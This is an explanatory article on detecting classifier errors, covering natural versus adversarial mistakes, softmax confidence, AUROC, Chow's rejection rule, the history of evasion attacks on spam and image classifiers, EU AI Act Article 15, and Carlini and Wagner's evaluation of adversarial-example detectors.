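# Detecting a classifier's own mistakes and adversarial attacks with one detector

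## Two ways a classifier goes wrong, and what an error detector does

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, for example a photograph to "cat", "dog" or "frog". Error detection is the task of deciding, for a single input, whether to trust the classifier's answer or reject it. Even good classifiers make mistakes, and *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) divides these into natural and adversarial errors. A natural error is a wrong classification of an input that nobody altered to cause it. Such errors can happen because some inputs are hard to classify. An adversarial error is a wrong classification caused by a deliberate, usually small, change to the input.

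Most of the research is on images, and much of it uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, with 10,000 of the pictures set aside for testing.

### From picture to answer

A neural network that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures receives each picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of the ten classes. Logits can be positive or negative and of any size, so a function called the softmax converts them into ten positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all ten.

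Suppose a classifier gives a picture logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog, and the other seven logits are low enough to ignore. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for dog and 0.04 for frog. The predicted class is cat because it has the largest value, and that value, 0.84, is the maximum softmax probability.

The softmax value of 0.84 for cat is an unreliable estimate of the chance that the picture shows a cat. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) reported that their CIFAR-10 network misclassified 4.96% of the test images, and that its maximum softmax probability on those images still averaged 80%. When they gave random noise to a network for handwritten digits, the figure was 91%. The exponential in softmax is partly responsible.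 If the cat logit in the example rises from 4 to 6, the value for cat rises from 0.84 to 0.98. But Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that wrong answers tend to have lower maximum values than right ones, so the maximum softmax probability is useful for ranking answers even though it is a poor probability. Shin and Kim (2026) still treat it as the standard baseline in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*.

### An alligator and a panda

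*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents a collection of photographs that were misclassified by classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. Different pictures of the same swimming alligator were classified as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Despite the paper's title, these are natural errors, because the researchers selected difficult photographs and did not alter them. They estimated that people classify about 90% of these photographs correctly.

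The best-known adversarial error starts from a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculated whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The loss is the quantity that training reduces. They then moved every value by the same tiny amount, ε, in the direction that raised the loss. The change is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where x is the picture, y its correct class, θ the network's weights and J the loss. They set ε to 0.007, the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image, so a person sees no difference. GoogLeNet classified the altered panda as a gibbon, as a caption in a later survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), states.

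Researchers count natural errors by comparing the classifier's answers with labels that people supplied, and some of those labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, checked ImageNet's validation images against a new human annotation and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers in one comparison missed, 61% were mislabelled. A detector is penalised for accepting a correct answer to a mislabelled image. In CIFAR-10, only 0.8% of labels conflict with the most common human vote, but this is still more than the 0.5% error rate of the most accurate CIFAR-10 classifier listed by Bunzel (2026) in *VanillaBench*.

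### The perturbation budget

If the changes had no limit, an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, usually written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured by a stated distance. Two distances are common, and both compare each value in the altered picture with the corresponding value in the original, typically on a scale from 0 (off) to 1 (full brightness).

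The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that it limits how much each pixel can change, but not how many pixels the attacker modifies. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It can stay small when the attacker makes many tiny changes or a few larger ones.

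*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers built to withstand attack, uses budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels, three colours). Shifting all of them by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Changing one value by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but is about sixteen times the L-infinity budget. Good results under one distance therefore don't guarantee good results under the other. Units also differ between papers. Bahat and colleagues use a scale of 0 to 255 and average their L2 figures over the pixels, so those figures can't be compared directly with a budget of 0.5.

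Croce and colleagues rely on budgets small enough that the true class should stay the same. An attack succeeds, by their definition, if the change lies within the budget and the predicted class differs from the correct one. Making no change at all also lies within the budget, so a picture that the classifier gets wrong from the start counts as a success for the attacker. Their main measure, robust accuracy, is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right under every allowed change, and it mixes natural and adversarial errors in one number. (A variant for systems with a detector, robust accuracy with detection, also gives credit for rejecting an altered picture.)

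### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

An error detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Some papers use a score for trust and reject whatever falls below the threshold; others use a score for suspicion and reject whatever rises above it. The simplest suspicion score is 1 minus the maximum softmax probability. Here it is for ten invented pictures, four of which the classifier gets wrong:

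| Picture | Maximum softmax probability | Suspicion score | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | wrong |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 | wrong |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | right |
| D | 0.70 | 0.30 | wrong |
| E | 0.78 | 0.22 | right |
| F | 0.85 | 0.15 | right |
| G | 0.90 | 0.10 | right |
| H | 0.94 | 0.06 | wrong |
| I | 0.97 | 0.03 | right |
| J | 0.99 | 0.01 | right |

With a threshold of 0.25, the detector rejects A, B, C and D. It catches three of the four wrong answers, so its true positive rate is 75%. It also rejects one of the six right answers, so its false positive rate is about 17%. It misses picture H, a high-confidence mistake. Catching H requires lowering the threshold to about 0.05, where the detector rejects all four wrong answers but also four right ones, C, E, F and G. The true positive rate rises to 100% and the false positive rate to 67%. Lowering the threshold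 reduces coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, and is meant to reduce selective risk, the error rate among those answers.

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUROC. An easier way to get the same number is to pair every wrong answer with every right one and count the pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher suspicion score. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. A and B each score higher than all six right answers, D scores higher than five, and H scores higher than only I and J, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

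Hendrycks and Gimpel preferred AUROC to plain accuracy because errors are rare. On their CIFAR-10 network, a detector that accepted every answer would be right 95% of the time and catch no errors. The maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.93, but AUROC doesn't account for how rare errors are. For example, if a detector rejected 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, then on 10,000 test images with 496 errors it would catch about 397 errors but also reject about 950 correct answers.

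### Wrong, unfamiliar or tampered with

A detector may reject an input because the classifier's answer is wrong, because the input is unlike the training data, or because somebody has tampered with it. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) formally defines wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. An answer is wrong when the network's output differs from the true class, so a different network can have a different set of errors. Whether an input is unfamiliar depends only on the training data. Tampering depends on the input's history, specifically whether someone altered it to cause a mistake.

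A classifier can get a familiar picture wrong and an unfamiliar one right. Guérin and colleagues show an unaltered frog from the CIFAR-10 test set, the same kind of picture as the training data, which their network misclassifies. They also show a cat brightened by a factor of four, which the network classifies correctly even though its accuracy at that brightness falls from 93.7% to 37.9%. (The brightening imitates a change of lighting and isn't meant to cause any particular mistake, so it isn't tampering in the sense used here.) It isn't obvious where unfamiliarity begins. At twice the original brightness, for example, the network is still right on 80.4% of pictures. The one clear case is an object that belongs to none of the classes, for which any answer must be wrong.

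Tampering can also fail to cause a mistake. In Bunzel's survey, the CIFAR-10 classifier that best withstands attack gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, and 75.28% right against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack programs, at a budget of 8/255. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (Han and Zhang, 2025), which trains one network to predict another's mistakes, deliberately keeps in its data the altered images that the classifier still gets right, and marks those answers as correct. A tampered picture also doesn't have to look unfamiliar. *TASTE* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, notes that attacked images may stay close to the training data in pixel terms and still cause severe errors.

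Guérin and colleagues measured how many of a network's errors go undetected when a detector flags unfamiliar images rather than errors. They mixed ordinary test images with unfamiliar ones in 54 combinations of dataset and network, and simulated an ideal detector that recognised every unfamiliar image. Even when the unfamiliar images all showed objects from unknown classes, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors fell on ordinary test images. It missed a larger share in some combinations where the "unfamiliar" images were attacked ones, even though it detected every attack.

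So a detector can be excellent at spotting tampering and still miss natural errors. *USAD* (2026) describes a method that distinguishes batches of attacked CIFAR-10 images from batches with a harmless shift, taken from the newer test set CIFAR-10.1. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of the harmless batches, its two statistics detected 99.57% and 99.93% of the attacked ones. But the method works on batches and does not assess whether the classifier's answer for a particular image is right. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that locate runways for landing aircraft. It also separates threatening inputs from actual failures, and treats the different kinds of monitor as complementary.

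People who rely on a classifier need to know when it is wrong, whatever the cause. Bahat and colleagues proposed using one detector to find errors regardless of their cause, and the maximum softmax probability shows why this is difficult. It averaged 80% on the natural errors of Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network, low enough to distinguish many of them from correct answers. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a different CIFAR-10 network, the wrong classes received an average probability of 96.6%, so a detector that trusts confident answers would miss most of these errors. An attacker who knows how the detector works can also search for a change that produces both a wrong class and a score that the detector accepts, whereas natural errors are not tuned to evade it.

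## How mistakes and attacks came to be studied apart (1957 to 2016)

In 1957, C. K. Chow published a rule for rejecting doubtful inputs in a setting with no attacker, and he analysed it further in 1970. Research on attacks began separately in 2004, with spam filters.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule gives the point at which rejecting an input, meaning giving no answer, becomes cheaper than risking a wrong answer. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs c. For example, if a mistake costs a company €10 and a human check costs €2, c is 2/10, or 0.2.

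Let p be the true probability of the most likely class for some input. A system that answers with this class will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its average cost on such inputs is 1 − p. Any other class is less likely and would cost more. Rejecting the input costs c. Rejection is therefore cheaper when 1 − p is greater than c, which is the same as p being less than 1 − c. When they are equal, either choice costs the same, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with rejection in that case:

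reject x if max η_z(x) ≤ 1 − c; otherwise answer with the class that has the largest η_z(x)

Here η_z(x) is the probability that input x belongs to class z. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. For an input with p = 0.84, answering has an average cost of 0.16, so the system should answer. At p = 0.70 the cost is 0.30, so it should reject. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same cost to point out that the decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold.

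The table applies the rule to 1,000 invented inputs, again with c = 0.2. The most likely class has a probability of 0.99 for 500 of them, 0.9 for 300, 0.7 for 150 and 0.5 for 50.

| Groups rejected | Inputs rejected | Expected wrong answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 105 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 200 | 35 | 75 |
| 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 500 | 5 | 105 |

Chow's rule rejects the groups at 0.5 and 0.7, which gives the lowest loss. Coverage falls to 80%, and selective risk falls from 10.5% to about 4.4%. Rejecting the 0.9 group as well would give the same loss as rejecting nothing.

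The table also shows diminishing returns. Rejecting the 50 least certain inputs avoids 25 errors, or one for every two rejections. Rejecting the 150 inputs at 0.7 avoids three errors for every ten rejections, and rejecting the 300 at 0.9 avoids only one for every ten. Chow's 1970 paper put this in general form. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold, expressed as a chance of error. The threshold in the example is 0.2, so the last inputs worth rejecting are those the system would get wrong one time in five.

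Chow's rule depends on knowing the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that these are usually unknown in real problems, and cites work by Fumera and others in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were far off. A neural network's maximum softmax probability is one such estimate, and it is often too high. Even so, Chow's rule remains the standard definition of optimal rejection. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) starts from it and shows that a different type of rejector, which compares two probability densities, can reproduce the rule's decisions for any rejection cost.

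### Accuracy as the remedy for ordinary mistakes

Benchmark competitions gave researchers little reason to use a rejection rule. A benchmark such as ImageNet ranks classifiers by the share of test images they get right, so a missing answer is as bad as a wrong one. In Chow's terms, c is 1, so the threshold drops to 0 and the best policy is to always answer.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes how early success in the ImageNet competition led researchers to use deep learning in object tracking, speech recognition and translation, while security received far less academic attention. By 2019, according to Bahat and colleagues, modern classifiers typically had a top-5 error of 4–5% on ImageNet, the share of images for which the correct class was not among their five best guesses. Researchers accepted that classifiers would make some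 natural errors and kept trying to raise accuracy.

Researchers competed over very small differences in error. Goodfellow and colleagues reported an average error of 0.782% on one version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. This was the best published result for that version, although it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

Higher accuracy reduces the number of wrong answers but doesn't identify the ones that remain. Some researchers continued to work on rejection, for example by building classifiers that learned during training which inputs to reject. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the maximum softmax probability as an error detector for deep networks.

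### Spam filters and the first attacks

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the start of research on attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and others studied spam filters. Lowd and Meek followed soon after. Both groups showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past a linear filter while leaving it readable.

A linear filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. Suppose "prize" has a weight of 3, "free" 2, "meeting" −2 and "regards" −1.5, and the filter blocks any message with a total above 0. A message containing "prize" and "free" scores 5. If the spammer misspells "prize" so that the filter no longer recognises it, the score falls to 2. Adding "meeting" and "regards" lowers it to −1.5, and the message gets through. A spammer who wants to make few changes starts with the words that have the largest weights. Before 2010, researchers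 had already proposed spreading the weights more evenly, so that the spammer would have to change more words.

Spammers also changed tactics in response to new filters. Biggio and Roli recount that spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005. Filter designers responded with software that read text from images, and spammers then added noise to make the text harder for software to read.

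*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) explains why detecting attacks differs from ordinary machine learning. Machine learning usually assumes that the data are stationary, so that future inputs come from the same population as the training data. Attackers break this assumption by altering their inputs to avoid detection, so an error rate measured on past messages is a poor guide to performance against them.

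The 2013 paper also gave a general method for computing evasions. The attack starts with a malicious file and the classifier's score g, which is negative for files classified as legitimate. It repeatedly makes the small change that lowers g fastest. If the file moves further from the original than a fixed limit, the attack brings it back to the edge of the allowed region. It stops when further steps no longer lower g. Biggio and colleagues aimed for the lowest possible score because a defender could move the threshold slightly and block files that had only just passed.

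They tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files that counted keywords in each file's structure. Removing content can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Each detector's threshold was set to flag only 0.5% of harmless files as malicious. A linear classifier missed almost every malicious file once the attacker had added 5 to 10 keywords. Attackers who didn't know the trained classifier did nearly as well by training their own copy on 100 sample files that the original had labeled.

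Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their scores hardly changed in some regions, which left the attack without a direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues made the attack much more effective by adding a term that pulled each file towards typical legitimate files. Another PDF detector had also seemed safer than it was. Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files, and suggested that the classifier's nonlinearity protected it. Biggio and Roli point out that this attack was suited to linear classifiers. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient method and found that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too.

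### Small changes to images

Szegedy and others arrived at a similar method in 2013 while studying a different problem. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see which features of a picture deep networks had learned to use, so they searched for the smallest change that would alter the predicted class. They expected changes to the background or the object itself, but the changes were almost invisible. The altered pictures often also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

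Biggio and colleagues had looked for the most confident mistake within a fixed limit on how much the input could change, whereas Szegedy and others looked for the smallest change that caused any mistake. Biggio and Roli consider the smallest change useful for studying how sensitive a network is, but less useful for testing security, since a real attacker has no reason to stop at the first wrong answer.

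The search used by Szegedy and others was slow. The one-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues applied to the panda in 2014 made attacks cheap enough to use during training. They also explained how invisible changes could have such a large effect. In a linear classifier, changing every input value by ε in the most damaging direction shifts the score by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of their weights. If ε is 0.01 and m is 0.1, the shift is 0.1 for 100 values but 100 for 100,000 values. (Whether natural errors have the same cause is a separate question, which researchers took up later.)

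### Which differences are real

Some of the reasons for studying mistakes and attacks separately come from differences between the problems themselves, such as who chooses the inputs. Chow's probabilities are frequencies in a population, such as how often pictures like a given one show cats. If an attacker picks a picture because the classifier gets it wrong, that frequency no longer describes the risk of a mistake.

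Average and worst cases also differ. Suppose a classifier is wrong on one in a million of the small changes an attacker could make to a picture. Random noise would almost never produce a mistake, but an attacker who can calculate the right change would produce one every time. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this difference on MNIST. Their attack caused errors on 89.4% of images. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size did not do meaningfully better, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

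Researchers choose what to detect partly out of habit. Those who study natural errors label each answer as right or wrong, while those who study attacks often label each input as altered or unaltered. Labeling inputs makes sense for a spam filter or malware detector, because a malicious file is worth blocking even if its disguise fails. It makes less sense for someone who just needs to know what is in a photograph, because rejecting an altered picture that still gets the right answer doesn't help them.

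The case for different remedies is stronger, because more accurate classifiers make fewer natural errors, while attackers have repeatedly adapted to new defences. Bahat and colleagues argue that a detector for natural errors can use a trained network, since nobody is searching for its loopholes, but they prefer a simpler score against attacks. Still, the option to reject an input is useful against both natural errors and attacks. Biggio and Roli describe a vision system for the iCub humanoid robot that recognised 28 objects and rejected images too far from its known training examples. Rejection helped against small adversarial changes but caused some extra mistakes on unaltered images. It failed against larger changes because the network's internal representation of the attacked image became indistinguishable from that of the wrong class.

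Mistakes and attacks have separate venues and benchmarks out of habit, not because the problems require them. Researchers on attacks had a workshop at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2007, a meeting at Dagstuhl in Germany in 2013 and a series of workshops on AI and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017. Meanwhile, image-recognition researchers were competing on accuracy. Biggio and Roli complain that work on deep networks after 2014 rediscovered methods already known from spam and malware research, including attacks that use a substitute classifier and attacks that take repeated gradient steps.

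### Does resisting attacks reduce accuracy?

Researchers later gained another reason to treat the goals separately when they found that training a classifier to withstand attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. In a simplified example in the style of Tsipras and others (2019), a classifier can use one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time and which a small change can't reverse. It can also use a thousand faint clues, each almost useless alone, whose average is right 99% of the time. An attacker can reverse every faint clue with a small change, which makes the average wrong 99% of the time. A classifier that relies only on the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without an attack, but on unaltered inputs it is four percentage points less accurate than one that uses the average.

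In the earliest results, however, adversarial training improved accuracy on ordinary inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method on MNIST, it reduced error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and from 1.14% to 0.782% with a larger network. MNIST is an easy task, though, and some later work did not find the same improvement. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) lists three papers that found a loss of accuracy, including the one by Tsipras and others, and two in support of the view that robustness and accuracy can be achieved together.

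In Bunzel's survey, the CIFAR-10 classifier that best withstands attacks still makes more than ten times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the most accurate one. Because these are different classifiers, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training for robustness or prove that robustness must reduce accuracy. The conflict between robustness and accuracy also concerns the classifier's own training. Adding a detector to an existing classifier doesn't change its answers, but it lowers coverage whenever the detector rejects a correct one.

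### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes a similar division. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in medical devices, education, employment and law enforcement. Paragraph 4, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 deals with unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It lists adversarial examples among the threats and describes them as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

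Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones. They match paragraph 4 to machine-learning research on noise and changing data, and paragraph 5 to research on attacks. Some natural errors don't clearly fit either paragraph. A wrong answer on a clear and familiar picture, for example, seems closest to paragraphs 1 and 3, which require providers to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use.

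The AI Act's division between robustness and cybersecurity appeared during drafting. The 2019 expert guidelines on which the Act builds included resistance to attacks under technical robustness, and a 2020 Commission white paper put it under robustness and accuracy. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, moved it to cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues say that this artificially splits the concept of cybersecurity, which in the earlier EU Cybersecurity Act covers both accidental and deliberate causes of harm. The mismatch matters in practice because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as evidence of compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

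Different standards may nevertheless be justified. The Act requires systems to be "resilient" to attacks, without adding "as possible", and Nolte and colleagues suggest that this standard may be slightly lower because providers have less control over attackers than over their own systems. They also accept that no provider can guarantee complete protection, since attackers adapt. But the Act does not require separate detectors. Paragraph 4 allows backup and fail-safe plans, and paragraph 5 lists detection as a possible measure against attacks. A detector that sends doubtful answers to a person could help meet both requirements if it were tested on ordinary mistakes and attacks.

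Later work on compliance keeps the two apart. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) puts them under one heading but assigns them different checks, with stress tests and monitoring for changes in the data for one and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, for the other. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also discusses adversarial and non-adversarial robustness separately. But it uses "robustness" for resistance to deliberate interference, which Nolte and colleagues place under cybersecurity, so the legal vocabulary is still unsettled.

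Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late, but left the wording of Article 15 unchanged. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the provision will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. For systems already on the market by those dates, the rules generally apply only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

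## Separate detectors for each problem, and the attacks that defeated one group (2016 to 2018)

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, August 2016) described three ways to detect attacked images. In October, they published their test of the maximum softmax probability. The October paper treats wrong answers and out-of-distribution inputs as two related problems and uses one score for both. It mentions detecting attacks only in a footnote, which refers readers to the August paper.

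### Confidence as a test for mistakes

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how well the maximum softmax probability separated right answers from wrong ones on several test sets. Their CIFAR-10 figures were given earlier, and the table adds their results for MNIST and for CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Test set | Classifier's error rate | Average maximum softmax probability on wrong answers | AUROC for detecting errors |
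|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 86% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 80% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |

Detection was worst where the classifier made the most mistakes. Because AUROC does not account for how rare errors are, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of rejected answers that are wrong. For CIFAR-10 this was 43%, far above the 5% for random rejection, but it still means that on average more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

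The method also worked on text. The AUROC was 0.82 for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and 0.96 for labelling words in newspaper articles by part of speech.

To test detection of unfamiliar inputs, Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed a classifier's usual test set with data from other sources. The maximum softmax probability distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95, and from random noise with an AUROC of 0.97. It did less well when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. For a network trained to label words in newspaper articles, the AUROC for detecting words from blogs was only 0.61.

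One experiment on speech shows that unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers can require different detectors. Hendrycks and Gimpel added background noise, such as the sound of an airport or a restaurant, to recordings for a network that identifies speech sounds. The noise raised the network's error rate only from 29.69% to 30.43%. The maximum softmax probability detected nine kinds of unfamiliar recording with an average AUROC of 0.80. An extra component, trained on clean and artificially distorted recordings, raised the average to 0.97. Hendrycks and Gimpel considered this an advantage, since a user may want to know that an input is unusual even if the network classifies it correctly. But a user who only wants to catch mistakes would gain little, because the noise caused few additional ones.

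### Other statistics for attacked images

The best of the three detectors in the August paper uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the patterns along which a set of images varies and ranks them from the most variation to the least. The detector works in four steps:

1. Find the principal components of the training images.
2. Describe a new image by one coefficient per component, scaled so that ordinary images vary equally on all of them.
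3. Keep only the coefficients of the lowest-ranked components. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 components, these start at the 2,500th.
4. Calculate the variance of these coefficients and reject the image if it is unusually high.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Against the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues had used on the panda, the AUROC was 1.0 on all three. Against an attack that takes many smaller steps, the AUROC was 1.0 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet.

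The second detector applies the idea behind the softmax baseline to attacks. Some attack programs stop once the wrong class has a probability of about 50%. Classifiers usually give ordinary images a higher maximum probability, so images attacked this way are easy to recognise. The third detector adds a component that redraws a handwritten digit from a short summary and the classifier's logits. An attack distorts the logits, which makes the redrawn digit differ more from the original. The detector used this difference to identify attacked digits with an AUROC of 0.96.

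Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detectors. When they required attacked images to have a typical variance in the lowest-ranked components, the search failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of CIFAR-10 images. The softmax detector was easier to evade. When they required a typical softmax output, the attack still succeeded on 83% of images, although the average L2 change rose from 0.43 to 1.38. They admitted that an attacker could bypass this detector, but argued that doing so made the change to the image more conspicuous. They proposed combining several imperfect detectors so that an attacker would have to evade them all.

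### Ten detectors under attack

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including the one based on principal components. They considered three attackers. The first knows only the classifier. The second also knows the trained detector in full. The third knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has no access to the trained detector itself.

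For the first attacker, Carlini and Wagner ran their own attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer, and counted how many altered images each detector caught. For the second, they searched for images that fooled the classifier and the detector together. They then compared the size of the change with the size needed without a detector, because a detector that didn't stop the attack could still be useful if it forced the attacker to make visible changes.

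The table shows six of the ten detectors.

| What the detector does | Attacker knows only the classifier | Attacker also knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an "attacked" class to the classifier | Catches 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, catching 70% means rejecting 40% of ordinary images | Every attack succeeds on MNIST, with 10% more change |
| Runs a second network on the classifier's inner layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10 but rejects 28% of ordinary images | Fails on CIFAR-10; attacks need 34% more change, still invisible |
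| Examines the lowest-ranked principal components | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Fails |
| Blurs the image before classifying it | Undoes 80% of the less confident attacks on MNIST | Fails, with no extra change needed |
| Compares the network's last hidden layer with training examples | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Fails on MNIST, but attacks need 86% more change, which people begin to notice |
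| Runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% of attacks succeed, with about five times as much change on CIFAR-10, still invisible |

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors had believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. This was partly because the original tests had used weak attacks. The detector attached to the inner layers caught 99% of images from two simpler attacks, including the one-step method, but did much worse against Carlini and Wagner's attack.

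The principal-component detector also benefited from how MNIST digits sit in the middle of the picture, which leaves the border pixels almost always at 0. The lowest-ranked components consist mainly of these pixels, and the last 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. An attack that slightly changes the border therefore produces an enormous statistical signal, which helps explain why Hendrycks and Gimpel had found attacked digits more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average. CIFAR-10 pictures have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between ordinary and attacked CIFAR-10 images.

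An attacker who knew the detector in use could evade it, and this was true of all ten detectors. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images were always too small to see. Detectors that were themselves neural networks did worst. Carlini and Wagner did not find this surprising, because if small changes can fool one network, they can also fool two. Keeping the trained detector secret didn't help much. When Carlini and Wagner used separate training images to train a copy of the detector that has an "attacked" class, 98% of the attacks on the copy also fooled the original.

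These results also cast doubt on Hendrycks and Gimpel's evidence for their detector. They had tried to evade it and mostly failed, but Carlini and Wagner succeeded by leaving the lowest-ranked components alone. In Carlini and Wagner's own first attempt against the detector with random parts switched off, the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. After they changed the quantity that the search minimised, 98% of attacks succeeded. A failed attack may therefore mean only that the attacker chose a poor search method.

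Dropout randomisation was the hardest detector to defeat. It runs the network about 30 times on the same image, with different parts randomly switched off each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. An ordinary image should get the same answer nearly every time, but a small malicious change may fool only some versions of the network. To evade the detector, an attacker has to find a change that fools nearly all of them, which is about as hard as attacking a network that the attacker cannot inspect. Carlini and Wagner called it the only defence in their study that they had not completely broken. It also most resembles a detector of natural errors, because its score measures the network's uncertainty about its answer. However, they tested it only on attacks, so their results don't show how well it would catch ordinary mistakes.

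Carlini and Wagner recommended testing any proposed detector against strong attacks, including attacks designed to evade it, and on other datasets besides MNIST. They also asked researchers to report the share of attacks caught when the detector rejects only 1% of ordinary images. They concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates attacked images from ordinary ones. The failure of ten detectors doesn't prove that no such property exists, but a later proof linking the detection of attacks to robust classification gave a more general reason for caution.

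### Why high confidence stops being reassuring

The maximum softmax probability was not among the ten detectors, but an attacker can defeat it. The earlier cat picture had logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog, which gave a maximum softmax probability of 0.84. If an attacker makes the smallest change that turns the answer into "dog", the logits might become 3 for cat, 3.1 for dog and 1 for frog. The maximum softmax probability then falls to 0.49, and a detector with a threshold of 0.8 rejects the answer.

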